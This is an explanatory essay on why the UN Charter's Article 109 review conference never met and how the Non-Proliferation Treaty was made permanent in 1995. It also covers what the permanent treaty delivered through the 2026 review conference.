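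The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1963) came out in September 1963, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1965) was two pages long. The Assembly renewed the committee again in December 1965. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) followed the committee's next meeting, in September 1967. The rapporteur was Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who became Secretary-General five years later. The Assembly renewed the committee once more, but the committee never proposed a date for the conference, and governments stopped using it.

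### How enlargement took away the case for a conference

In 1955 Thailand gave two practical reasons for a conference, the admission of new members and the shortage of Council seats for Asia and Africa. Both problems were solved without one. That December, three weeks after the vote on resolution 992 (X), the great powers agreed on a package that admitted sixteen states at once.

Latin American states and Spain proposed enlarging the Security Council in 1956, but the Soviet Union linked the proposal to the dispute over China's seat, and African states thought the early plans gave them too little representation. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted amendments under Article 108 that took the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the majority it needed from seven votes to nine. China was the only permanent member to vote in favour; the Soviet Union and France voted against,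 and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the amendments, which came into force in August 1965.

The amendments that added four seats to the Security Council are the best evidence that permanent members can yield to pressure over the Charter. Dozens of newly independent states wanted the change, and both sides in the Cold War were competing for their friendship. It helped that the amendments left the veto alone. The five now needed four elected members to vote with them instead of two, which made it harder for them to get decisions adopted, but each could still block a decision. Voting for or against four more seats was also much simpler than agreeing on the agenda of a general review.

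In 1969 Colombia revived the subject with an agenda item on "suggestions regarding the review of the Charter". After five years of discussion, the Assembly created an ad hoc committee in 1974, and in 1975 turned it into a Special Committee on the Charter, with the wider task of strengthening the UN's role. The Soviet Union led the opposition. China, whose seat had passed to the People's Republic in 1971, spoke in favour of a review, which suited its claim to represent the poorer countries.

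The Special Committee studies proposals from governments and reports on them, but it has no mandate to schedule or convene a conference. It works by general agreement, so a permanent member can hold up a proposal there long before ratification. The committee has produced useful texts, including a 1982 declaration on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and in the 1990s it helped to prepare the Assembly's finding that the enemy-state clauses were obsolete. It still exists, and the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page for the Assembly's 64th session, in 2009, lists its report as an annual item. After 1975 governments had a permanent place to discuss the Charter, and so had less reason to ask for a conference.

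### Is Article 109(3) spent?

In 1955 the General Assembly and the Security Council both decided to hold a conference, and neither has revoked the decision. Some supporters of a conference argue that the decision therefore still stands and that only a date is missing. If they are right, the Assembly might be able to set the date by an ordinary majority, without the two-thirds vote that Article 109(1) requires.

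Sweden's delegate raised this problem before the vote. He said that paragraph 3 was valid at the tenth session only, and that a later attempt to fix the date by simple majority would look like a way of evading paragraph 1. The wording supports him. Paragraph 1 refers to a conference "at a date and place to be fixed" by two-thirds of the Assembly and the required number of Council members. Paragraph 3 provides only for a decision to hold the conference and does not mention who sets the date. So even if the 1955 decision remains valid, there is a good argument that fixing the date requires a two-thirds vote. The Swedish delegate added that, in that case, the Assembly gained nothing by deciding early.

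Lawyers at the time also questioned whether resolution 992 (X) was a proper use of paragraph 3, since a decision that set no date might not count as a decision to hold a conference. Thailand's delegate, a sponsor of the resolution, disagreed, arguing that a conference the tenth session approved in principle would not need the two-thirds vote again.

When the Security Council grew, the Assembly amended Article 109(1) in 1965 to require the votes of any nine Council members. It left "any seven members" in paragraph 3 because, according to the UN's introductory note to the Charter, the Assembly and the Council had already "acted upon" that paragraph in 1955. This fits the view that paragraph 3 is spent, and it is hard to believe that anyone meant seven votes in a Council of fifteen to be enough for a future conference. But acting on a provision usually produces a decision, and nothing in the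 note indicates that the 1955 decision has expired.

The most defensible position is probably that paragraph 3 cannot be used again, and that the decision taken under it was never cancelled but sets no deadline. The dispute matters less in practice than the argument suggests. Among 193 members, a majority of the whole is 97 and two-thirds is 129. If supporters could find only 97 votes, many governments would regard the conference as unlawful, and it could still recommend changes only by a two-thirds vote. In 1955 the resolution got 43 votes from a membership of 60, more than two-thirds, so the sponsors had enough support to fix a date even under the stricter rule but chose not to.

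### Review clauses in plans to enlarge the Council

States have continued to propose reviews to win support for new privileges. In 1997 Razali Ismail, the Malaysian president of the Assembly, suggested adding five permanent members without a veto and holding a review ten years later. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all wanted permanent seats, proposed six new ones in a draft resolution. The new permanent members would in principle have had the same rights as the old, but would not have used the veto until a review, fifteen years after the amendments came into force, had settled the question. This reversed the bargain of 1945 by withholding the privilege at first, so a review that reached no agreement would have left the new members without a veto while the original five kept theirs. The African Union, which wanted two permanent seats with a veto from the start, proposed its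 own draft, and neither came to a vote. The 2024 Pact for the Future, a declaration that the Assembly adopted at a summit, recommended that states consider a review clause as part of any reform of the Council.

### The present campaign

Calls for an Article 109 conference revived as the UN approached its eightieth anniversary in 2025. In 2023 a panel appointed by the Secretary-General and led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Stefan Löfven, former leaders of Liberia and Sweden, recommended that the 2024 UN summit announce a conference on Security Council reform. The summit did not announce one, and its pact committed governments only to step up talks on the future of the veto, including limits on its scope and use, with no deadline. The World Federalist Movement and other civil society groups have taken up the campaign, generally relying on Article 109(1), which avoids the dispute over whether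 the 1955 decision still stands.

Brazil has given the idea of a review conference its most prominent government support. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the Assembly in September 2024 that the Charter had never had a comprehensive reform, and the next day he told a meeting of G20 foreign ministers that Brazil was considering a proposal to convene a conference under Article 109. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called in his speech that month for an end to the single-state veto and for new permanent seats, and he returned to the subject in 2025, but he did not propose an Article 109 conference as the way to achieve these changes. Many governments want to change the Council, but far fewer support a conference to do it.

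Campaigners argue, as Thailand did in 1955, that a conference would draw more public attention than one item on a crowded Assembly agenda. Their opponents fear that reopening the Charter would endanger its existing provisions, above all the ban on the use of force. The ratification rule partly addresses this fear, since no provision could be removed without the consent of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It would not prevent the other harm delegates feared in 1955, a long and bitter conference that ends in deadlock and weakens the UN.

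The permanent members have expressed sympathy for particular candidates but offered little else. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, China and Russia joined a declaration that called for comprehensive reform of the UN and supported a greater role for Brazil and India, including in the Security Council. They made no offer on the veto. Both governments usually present themselves as defending the Charter against Western attempts to replace it with other rules, an argument close to the one the Soviet Union made in 1955.

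The United States, which pressed for a review in the 1950s, has moved furthest from its earlier position. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations, and in January 2026 he directed his government to withdraw from 66 of them, including about thirty UN bodies. American opposition couldn't prevent a conference, which would need only 129 votes in the General Assembly and nine in the Security Council. Campaigners had neither when the UN turned eighty in October 2025. Even if a conference met, the US Senate could still block any amendment it recommended.

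## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: from a 25-year term to permanence in 1995

Governments could put off the Charter's review conference indefinitely because nothing depended on its taking place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a stronger clause, which set a first term of 25 years and required a conference at the end of it to decide by majority vote how long the treaty should last. That conference met on time, in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, and made the treaty permanent.

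### The privilege, and what expiry would have done to it

Only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These are the same five countries that hold the veto in the Security Council. They promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them, but they may keep their own. All other parties renounce such weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline.

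Article VIII makes these terms very hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. A non-nuclear state therefore also has a veto while it sits on the Board, which had 35 members in 1995, but only the five have one regardless of Board membership. An amendment also binds only the states that ratify it, unlike an amendment to the UN Charter.

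A majority of the parties could decide how long to extend the treaty, and no nuclear-weapon state could block the decision. But the majority could only extend the existing terms, because any change to them required an amendment under Article VIII. The coffee exporters, by contrast, could rewrite their quotas whenever their agreement ran out.

Expiry would also have done little to the privilege itself. The five nuclear-weapon states would still have had their weapons, and every other state would have been free to build some. By contrast, if the Security Council veto lapsed, the permanent members would have one vote each like every other member. The nuclear-weapon states strongly wanted to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty from lapsing, so the end of the term gave the other states something to bargain with, though many of them had as much to fear from a neighbour's bomb as the United States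 or Russia did.

### Why the treaty had a term at all

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of unlimited duration to the disarmament committee in Geneva. A state that knows a ban will end in 20 years can spend that time building reactors, training engineers and accumulating plutonium. Its neighbours will expect this and have reason to do the same. The Soviet Union especially wanted to keep West Germany from ever having a bomb.

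The main resistance came from allies of the United States. Italy sat on the committee. West Germany did not, so it worked through Washington and NATO. The superpowers were asking both countries to give up for ever a weapon that Britain and France had, and to rely on American protection that might not last, since any member could leave NATO from 1969. Both also had growing nuclear industries and could not tell whether inspections would expose their commercial secrets or put them at a disadvantage against competitors in the five nuclear-weapon states, whose plants the treaty did not open to inspectors.

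Italy proposed that the treaty should run for a fixed number of years and then renew itself, but only for governments that had not given notice to leave. Switzerland, which was not on the committee, argued that a state could hardly bind itself for ever in a field that was changing so quickly, and suggested a fixed term followed by a conference on renewal. The superpowers' revised drafts of January 1968 were closer to the Swiss idea. Under the final text, states would not decide individually whether to continue, as Italy had proposed, but would all be bound by a single decision, even if they had opposed it. A dissatisfied state would have to use the withdrawal clause, Article X(1), which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests.

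### What the conference could decide

The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, read out Article X(2) before the decision, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). The article required a conference to be held 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all parties, which was 90 of 178, so abstaining or being absent had the same effect as voting no.

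Article X(2) let the parties extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for several. They could not let it end in 1995. A single fixed period would have ended the treaty when it expired, because Article X(2) provides for only one extension conference and nobody would have had the power to extend the treaty again. Venezuela proposed a 25-year extension followed by another extension conference, which drew this objection.

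A series of periods avoided the difficulty, since the 1995 conference could set the whole series at once. It still had to settle what would happen at the end of each period. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), an account by the conference's president and a UN colleague, describes two answers that circulated beforehand. George Bunn and Charles Van Doren, two American experts on the treaty, suggested that each new period should begin automatically unless a majority voted against it. South African officials proposed that each new period should require a majority in favour. Without a majority either way, the treaty would continue under the first plan but lapse under the second.

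| Plan | Who put it forward | What would have happened in 2020 if states agreed on nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Canada and its co-sponsors | The treaty continues. |
| Indefinite extension with a list of disarmament measures | Mexico | The treaty continues. |
| Rolling 25-year periods, unless a majority objects | Bunn and Van Doren; later Indonesia and its co-sponsors | The treaty continues. |
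| Rolling 25-year periods, each needing a majority in favour | South Africa, before the conference | The treaty ends. |
| One 25-year period, then another conference | Venezuela | The treaty probably ends. |

Only the first three plans reached the conference as formal proposals, so in 1995 no government asked for a formal vote on a plan under which the treaty would end by default. Even Indonesia's plan, the main alternative to permanence, would have kept the treaty in force unless a majority of all its parties voted to end it. Malaysia, which supported the plan, acknowledged that it would in effect have extended the treaty indefinitely.

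The clause did not settle what would follow if no plan won a majority in 1995. The treaty had entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the 25 years ended six weeks before the conference opened. Governments went on treating it as binding and seem to have assumed that it would last until they decided otherwise, though Algeria's delegate spoke of a treaty whose validity had been "nearing expiration". Nigeria asked for a legal interpretation of the options from the UN Secretariat. The preparatory committee could not agree to this, so the General Assembly requested a compilation of governments' own views instead.

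### Ninety votes

The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted permanence, as did most of their allies. China, which like France had joined the treaty only in 1992, never opposed permanence but said only that it wanted a "smooth" extension. In September 1994, seven months before the conference, barely half the parties attended a preparatory meeting. This alarmed the supporters of permanence, Michal Onderco writes in his introduction to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020). The book is the transcript of a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam, where diplomats who had attended the New York conference discussed the events with historians.

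Michael Weston, who led the British delegation, called the campaign that followed "the most extensive lobbying campaign that I have ever known". It brought states to New York that had no permanent representatives there. The European Union, which had just adopted a common foreign policy, made extension the subject of one of its first joint actions. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort, travelled from capital to capital because he feared that many ambassadors at the UN made policy on their own. Jaap Ramaker, a Dutch diplomat who chaired one of the conference's committees, thought that even a promise made in a capital might not reach the delegate in New York.

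The American delegation wanted pledges that states could not easily go back on. Canada therefore collected signatures for a short draft decision extending the treaty indefinitely. A government that had publicly sponsored the draft would find it hard to vote for anything else, and if the sponsors were a majority, the result would be clear before any vote. Sven Jurschewsky, whom the Canadian government had assigned in 1992 to plan for the extension, recalled that his team built a database of every party's policy, sorted countries into groups that got on with one another, and then "told different stories to different people".

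The nuclear-weapon states also made some concessions before the conference. The United States gave up its demand for a right to leave a future nuclear test ban after ten years, and Britain and France stopped asking for exceptional tests. On 11 April, days before the conference opened, the Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting non-nuclear states from nuclear attack, but it was not the binding guarantee that many of them wanted. Dhanapala and Rydell call the whole approach a "lowest cost strategy".

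Some of the lobbying was rougher. Christopher Westdal, Canada's ambassador, said in an interview afterwards that "of course pressure was applied". Participants in the Onderco and Nuti volume said that the White House contacted the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela, asking Mexico to silence the head of its delegation and Venezuela to remove its own. Mexico had recently joined a free trade area with the United States and Canada. Venezuela's Adolfo Taylhardat left the conference, reportedly because he disagreed with his government's policy. Mexico's Miguel Marín Bosch, an outspoken advocate of nuclear disarmament, stayed but was unusually quiet.

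Despite this effort, the majority was not yet secure when the speeches began. A tally by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, found 79 delegations in favour of indefinite extension, eleven short of a majority. Of these, 35 explicitly supported it without conditions. Seven Arab states made their support conditional on every state joining the treaty, which in their region meant Israel. Three delegations opposed indefinite extension, 18 expressed no preference, and about 60 of the 175 parties present did not speak. Dhanapala then talked privately to the uncommitted delegations and found most of them leaning towards permanence.

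The non-aligned countries, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing states, could have defeated the plan by voting together, so Graham aimed only to stop them from adopting a common position. They had trouble finding one anyway. Many objected to permanence, but for different reasons, and no large group backed any single alternative. When their ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference, South Africa and Benin argued for permanence, and the meeting ended without a joint position.

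### The ballot that nobody held

The parties had agreed that voting would begin on 10 May, that all the plans would go to a vote together, and that if none had a majority they would drop the least popular and vote again. But the non-aligned countries wanted a secret ballot, to shield their members from pressure, and the Western and Eastern European groups wanted an open one. The dispute kept the conference from adopting its rules of procedure for almost its whole length. The Secretariat eventually prepared for both kinds of vote.

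The sponsors' signatures would have been less useful in a secret ballot. William Potter, an American scholar who sat on Kyrgyzstan's delegation, said at the Rotterdam meeting that nobody could be sure the signatories would honour their pledges in secret. Some governments that supported permanence also wanted a secret ballot, which Dhanapala interpreted as an assertion of independence. Mexico's draft was another risk because it combined permanence with disarmament commitments that many sponsors of Canada's draft liked. If all the plans had been on one ballot, some of those sponsors might have chosen Mexico's.

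According to the United Nations record, Canada had tabled its draft on behalf of 103 parties by the 5 May deadline. Eight more joined later, bringing the total to at least 111, well over the 90 required. Indonesia's proposal for rolling periods had ten co-sponsors and later gained three more. Mexico's proposal had none.

Graham had told Dhanapala that the United States would vote only for indefinite extension and would be content to win by one vote. Dhanapala himself preferred rolling 25-year periods, but cared most about avoiding a public split, which he thought would weaken the treaty however long its term. Some states that wanted permanence shared this concern. Harald Müller, who advised the German delegation, recalled that lawyers in Bonn feared legal challenges to a vote held without agreed rules.

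Dhanapala had the conference record that a majority supported indefinite extension, which delegates who disliked permanence could accept as a fact about other governments. In his first draft, the conference decided "by consensus" that this majority existed. Some delegations were willing to admit that there was a majority but not to be counted in it, so he removed "by consensus". In the final version, the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists among States Party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension".

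On 11 May 1995 the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, told delegates that a majority clearly existed for extending the treaty indefinitely, that a vote was unnecessary, and that he would take the decisions as adopted if he heard no objection. No one objected, but Malaysia's delegate then insisted that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria's delegate thought that several other states would have sided with his country "in a free and fair vote".

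Any one of these delegations could have objected before the decision was adopted. An objection would first have forced a vote on whether to use a secret ballot. If the ballot had then been open, Canada's bare draft would almost certainly have won, and the opponents would have lost the accompanying promises that Dhanapala had negotiated. The supporters of permanence also had reason to avoid a vote, because they couldn't be certain of winning a secret one.

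### The price of avoiding a vote

Those promises originated in a speech by Alfred Nzo, South Africa's foreign minister, on 19 April. His country had built nuclear weapons under apartheid and dismantled them, and its first democratic government, under Nelson Mandela, was about a year old. Nzo announced that South Africa supported indefinite extension in principle. He also proposed stronger reviews of the treaty and a statement of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament that would serve as a "yardstick" of each state's performance. The South African diplomat Abdul Minty recalled that the American vice president accepted the idea at a meeting the next day.

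The participants still disagree about where the idea came from. Jurschewsky said in Rotterdam that he and a South African official, Peter Goosen, began working it out at a pool table in an English conference centre and finished a draft the day before the New York conference opened. Minty replied that South African officials had no authority for such talks and that the proposal came out of his government's own debate. The origin matters for judging how hard a bargain the non-nuclear states struck. If Jurschewsky is right, a government committed to permanence helped to write the concessions, and it presumably chose ones that the nuclear-weapon states could accept.

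Dhanapala negotiated the details of the four-part package with a group of about 25 delegations. According to the Onderco and Nuti volume, most governments had no say in the wording.

Decision 1 strengthened the reviews. The parties would go on meeting every five years, and preparatory committees would normally meet in each of the three years before a review conference. These committees had dealt mostly with procedure, but would now discuss how to carry out the treaty and would make recommendations. Reviews would consider future steps as well as past performance.

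**Decision 2** set out principles and objectives for non-proliferation and disarmament. It called for a treaty by the end of 1996 banning all nuclear tests, early agreement on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. Only the test ban had a deadline. Malaysia and others had asked for specific disarmament measures with deadlines, but the nuclear-weapon states had refused. They accepted the document partly because it contained no timetable for disarmament.

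**Decision 3** extended the treaty.

The fourth part, a resolution on the Middle East, came from the Arab states. Egypt had told Washington in 1994 that it could not support permanence unless Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty, took a concrete step towards joining. Israel took no such step, and on 9 May fourteen Arab states tabled a resolution calling on it by name to join. The Americans wanted the name removed, and Egypt would not sponsor a text without it. The United States then sponsored a version with Russia and Britain, which had agreed to do so without seeing the text. This version called on all states in the region to join the treaty, accept inspections and work for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

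Egypt accepted that it could not prevent the extension, because the decision needed only a majority and 111 other governments wanted to prolong the treaty. But Dhanapala and the sponsors wanted to avoid a vote, so Egypt used the threat of calling one as leverage to obtain the resolution.

### Was the extension conditional?

Iran's delegate told the conference that Decisions 1 and 2 were "part and parcel" of the extension and that the parties had agreed to a *conditional* indefinite extension. Egypt said the four texts formed a package, though it did not support the extension. South Africa called the decisions interlinked but urged all states to carry them out without "conditionality". Canada used the phrase "permanence with accountability".

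The nuclear-weapon states had tried to rule out the Iranian reading during the drafting. Participants in Rotterdam recalled that an early version listed the three decisions on a single line, which the drafters split into three so that nobody could infer that the third decision depended on the others. But the preamble of Decision 3 still emphasizes Decisions 1 and 2, because Ali Alatas, Indonesia's foreign minister, had pressed for explicit links between the texts. Decision 2 also refers to the strengthened reviews.

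Dhanapala described the extension as legally binding and the other two decisions as "politically binding", though he did not mean they were optional. According to Dhanapala and Rydell, the texts were technically separate, but the conference would not have extended the treaty without a vote if any of the other texts had been missing. Graham later wrote that failure to meet the commitments in Decision 2 would endanger the treaty's permanent status. Russian diplomats maintained that none of the accompanying promises had legal force.

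The Russian view of the extension itself is legally hard to fault. A condition needs a consequence, and no provision of Decision 3 suspends or shortens the extension if the test ban comes late or the arsenals grow. Article X(2) provided for one decision by one conference, and the parties made it on 11 May 1995. The decision's preamble emphasizes other documents, but that doesn't make them terms of the decision.

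The political claim is much stronger. The delegates all knew that the promises had secured the extension without a vote, and a government that broke them would be open to accusations of bad faith at every later review. The only other penalty would be the risk that disappointed states might leave the treaty. Syria's delegate complained, accurately, that the treaty's shortcomings would from then on be remedied only through the good faith of the nuclear-weapon states.

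### Lost leverage or a treaty worth keeping

Critics of the 1995 extension think the non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure, because the nuclear-weapon states needed their votes when the term ended. That need had already produced movement on the test ban, which the non-aligned countries had sought at every earlier review. The reviews of 1980 and 1990 had failed without winning it. Nigeria's delegate argued that permanence would remove the urgency from disarmament, and Malaysia's that it gave the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche". Dhanapala shared some of this concern. He thought the possibility of a future refusal to extend the treaty would have given the five nuclear-weapon states a substantial incentive to keep their commitments.

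There is also evidence that states voted for extension in return for less than they might have obtained. According to the Onderco and Nuti volume, the United States was prepared to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, but never had to offer one. The other nuclear-weapon states might not have followed, since China would not change its position on such promises. Still, the non-aligned countries had wanted this guarantee for decades, and might have got Washington to offer it had they been more united.

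The other explanation is that most governments wanted a permanent treaty for their own sake. The strongest evidence comes from the countries that had insisted on a fixed term. By 1995 reunified Germany, Italy and Japan all supported permanence, and no great power was forcing Germany to do so. Müller described a dispute inside the German foreign ministry, where the disarmament office opposed indefinite extension and the non-proliferation office favoured it. The foreign minister and the chancellor decided for permanence. The uncertainties of the 1960s had largely gone. German industry had operated under inspections for two decades, and NATO had survived the Cold War. This is what one would expect from Koremenos's idea of a trial period, at least for the treaty's length.

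South Africa's delegate likewise said that a weaker treaty would severely endanger his country's security, and that no other agreement bound all five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. A state with no nuclear ambitions gains from the treaty mainly because its neighbours are also bound. It would lose that protection if the treaty ended, so its threat to end the treaty is not very believable.

Egypt objected that a permanent treaty would bind it while Israel, the neighbour that worried it most, remained outside it. Syria made the same objection. Both refused to support the extension, and they were among the states with the least to gain from it.

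A secret ballot might have decided between these explanations, but none was held. Malaysia claimed that one would have changed the outcome. This is possible, because the 111 signatures came after heavy lobbying, but it is unproven, and Dhanapala's private soundings matched the signatures. A majority probably did prefer permanence to any alternative, but many of these states would have liked more in exchange and didn't press for it. Some feared offending Washington, and others had no agreed list of demands. Potter recalled that many small delegations weren't thinking about leverage and had come to discuss matters such as the environmental damage from uranium mining.

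The critics may also overrate what they lost. Under Indonesia's plan, the treaty would have continued in 2020 unless a majority of its parties, by then about 190, voted to end it. The five could have faced that deadline fairly calmly, because most of the voters would have been deciding whether to keep a treaty that protected them. South Africa's earlier version would have worried the five much more, because each renewal would have required a majority vote in favor. South Africa had dropped that proposal by May 1995.

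The parties made their only decision on duration on 11 May, before they had finished reviewing how the treaty had worked. The committee on disarmament was deadlocked, and its 32-page report was full of bracketed passages that delegations had not agreed on. The conference closed the next day without a final declaration. Once the treaty was permanent, a state that wanted to use the treaty's survival as leverage had only the withdrawal clause, and Dhanapala worried that a state might someday use it.

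## What the permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty delivered, 1995 to 2026

The promises that got the treaty extended without a vote in 1995 covered a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, smaller nuclear arsenals and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments came closest to keeping the promise of a test ban.

### The test ban

At the 1995 conference, the parties asked the nuclear-weapon states to exercise "utmost restraint" until a test ban was in force. China conducted a nuclear test on 15 May, three days after the conference closed, and France began its last series of tests that September. Both countries stopped testing and signed the ban in 1996.

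Negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides only by consensus. India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted a timetable for disarmament and refused its consent without one. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, according to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, an anti-nuclear doctors' federation. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September.

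Although 179 states have ratified the test ban, it is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

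Governments have mostly behaved as if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. But this restraint is voluntary, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. The 1995 text asked only for the negotiations to finish by 1996. The nuclear-weapon states met that deadline, but three of the five are now among the states preventing the treaty from entering into force.

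### The ban on producing weapons material

The parties had also called for immediate talks on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, but negotiations have not begun, according to *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group. Governments disagree about whether the ban should cover existing stocks. Pakistan, which has less material than India, has insisted that it should and has refused to agree to talks on any other basis.

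The Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance* points out that states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons are already barred from producing fissile material for weapons. A new ban would therefore mainly restrict the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, and any one of them can block talks in the Conference on Disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states are not solely to blame for the failure to agree on a ban, but they have lost little by it.

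### Warheads then and now

The five had also promised to reduce their arsenals, without saying by how much. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world had more than 70,000 warheads at their mid-1980s peak and over 17,000 in 2013. The nearest clear figure to 1995 is 35,300 to 38,000 for January 1997, which Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* quotes from an American arms control coalition. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives 12,187 for January 2026.

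On these figures, the total has fallen by about two-thirds since 1997, but the decline has slowed from roughly 3,000 warheads a year in the decade before 1997 to about 800 a year since. These rates are approximate because the counts come from different compilers, but the steepest fall clearly began before the treaty became permanent.

The cuts were also uneven. Between 2013 and 2026 the American warhead total fell from about 7,700 to 5,042 and the Russian total from about 8,500 to 5,420, while China's rose from about 250 to 620 (Kristensen and Norris for 2013; SIPRI 2026 for 2026). Britain's total stayed at about 225.

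The world total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and dismantling them accounts for most of the recent decline. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) found that stockpiles available for use grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, as dismantlement slows and new deployments speed up. In March 2026 France announced an increase in its arsenal.

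New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. He argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligations. For most of the period since 1995, the United States and Russia could at least point to their shrinking arsenals, but that defence is getting harder to make.

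### The Middle East zone

Egypt and the other Arab states had the clearest claim to something in return for the extension, because they had let it go through in exchange for the Middle East resolution. The resolution led to almost nothing for fifteen years. The 2010 review conference then agreed that its sponsors, the United States, Russia and Britain, would help convene a meeting in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 the United States announced that the meeting would not take place. Egypt walked out of a preparatory session for the next review conference the following spring.

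In 2018 the Arab states had the General Assembly call a conference on the zone instead. The conference has met regularly since 2019, but the United States and Israel do not attend. At the seventh session, in November 2026, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that the American absence was regrettable but had no practical effect, and that Israel's refusal was the main obstacle, according to Javan Online's *روسیه* (2026), a report in Persian. The sessions are to continue until the participants have drafted a binding treaty. Israel, which has an estimated 90 warheads, has still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

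### Six review conferences

The parties kept the promise to go on meeting, roughly every five years. These conferences adopt their final documents by consensus.

| Year | Outcome | Who or what prevented agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreed document with thirteen steps towards disarmament | Nobody |
| 2005 | None | The United States would not reaffirm the commitments of 2000; Egypt and Iran disputed the agenda |
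| 2010 | Agreed plan of 64 actions, including the Middle East meeting | Nobody |
| 2015 | None | The United States, with Britain and Canada, rejected the terms for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | None | Russia rejected references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it had occupied in Ukraine |
| 2026 | None | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph naming Iran |

Even the two successful review conferences produced little that lasted. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The thirteen steps agreed that year included preserving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, but the United States left that treaty in 2002.

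### The third failure in a row

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran for the second time in less than a year. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidents (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft early to give delegations more time to bargain over it.

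By his own count he produced four versions. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight, with the largest cuts in the section on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that later versions removed or weakened the first draft's criticism of expanding arsenals and its references to a successor to New START, to promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to the principle that "indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession". That principle would have recorded that the parties did not give the five nuclear-weapon states a right to keep their weapons for ever when they made the treaty permanent.

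Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together on these deletions, although they disagreed about most other things. The final draft asked for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions, instead of calling for negotiations. Article VI already obliges the parties to negotiate on disarmament, so the draft was weaker than the treaty itself, an objection the Arms Control Association made in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The other parties did keep a passage supporting the test ban, despite American opposition.

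Just after midnight on the last day, Viet issued a text that omitted the paragraphs on North Korea and on American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries, as well as the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. One paragraph remained in brackets, which usually mark text that delegations have not agreed on. It stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran had already accepted that obligation as a party without nuclear weapons, but it objected to this wording and to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence.

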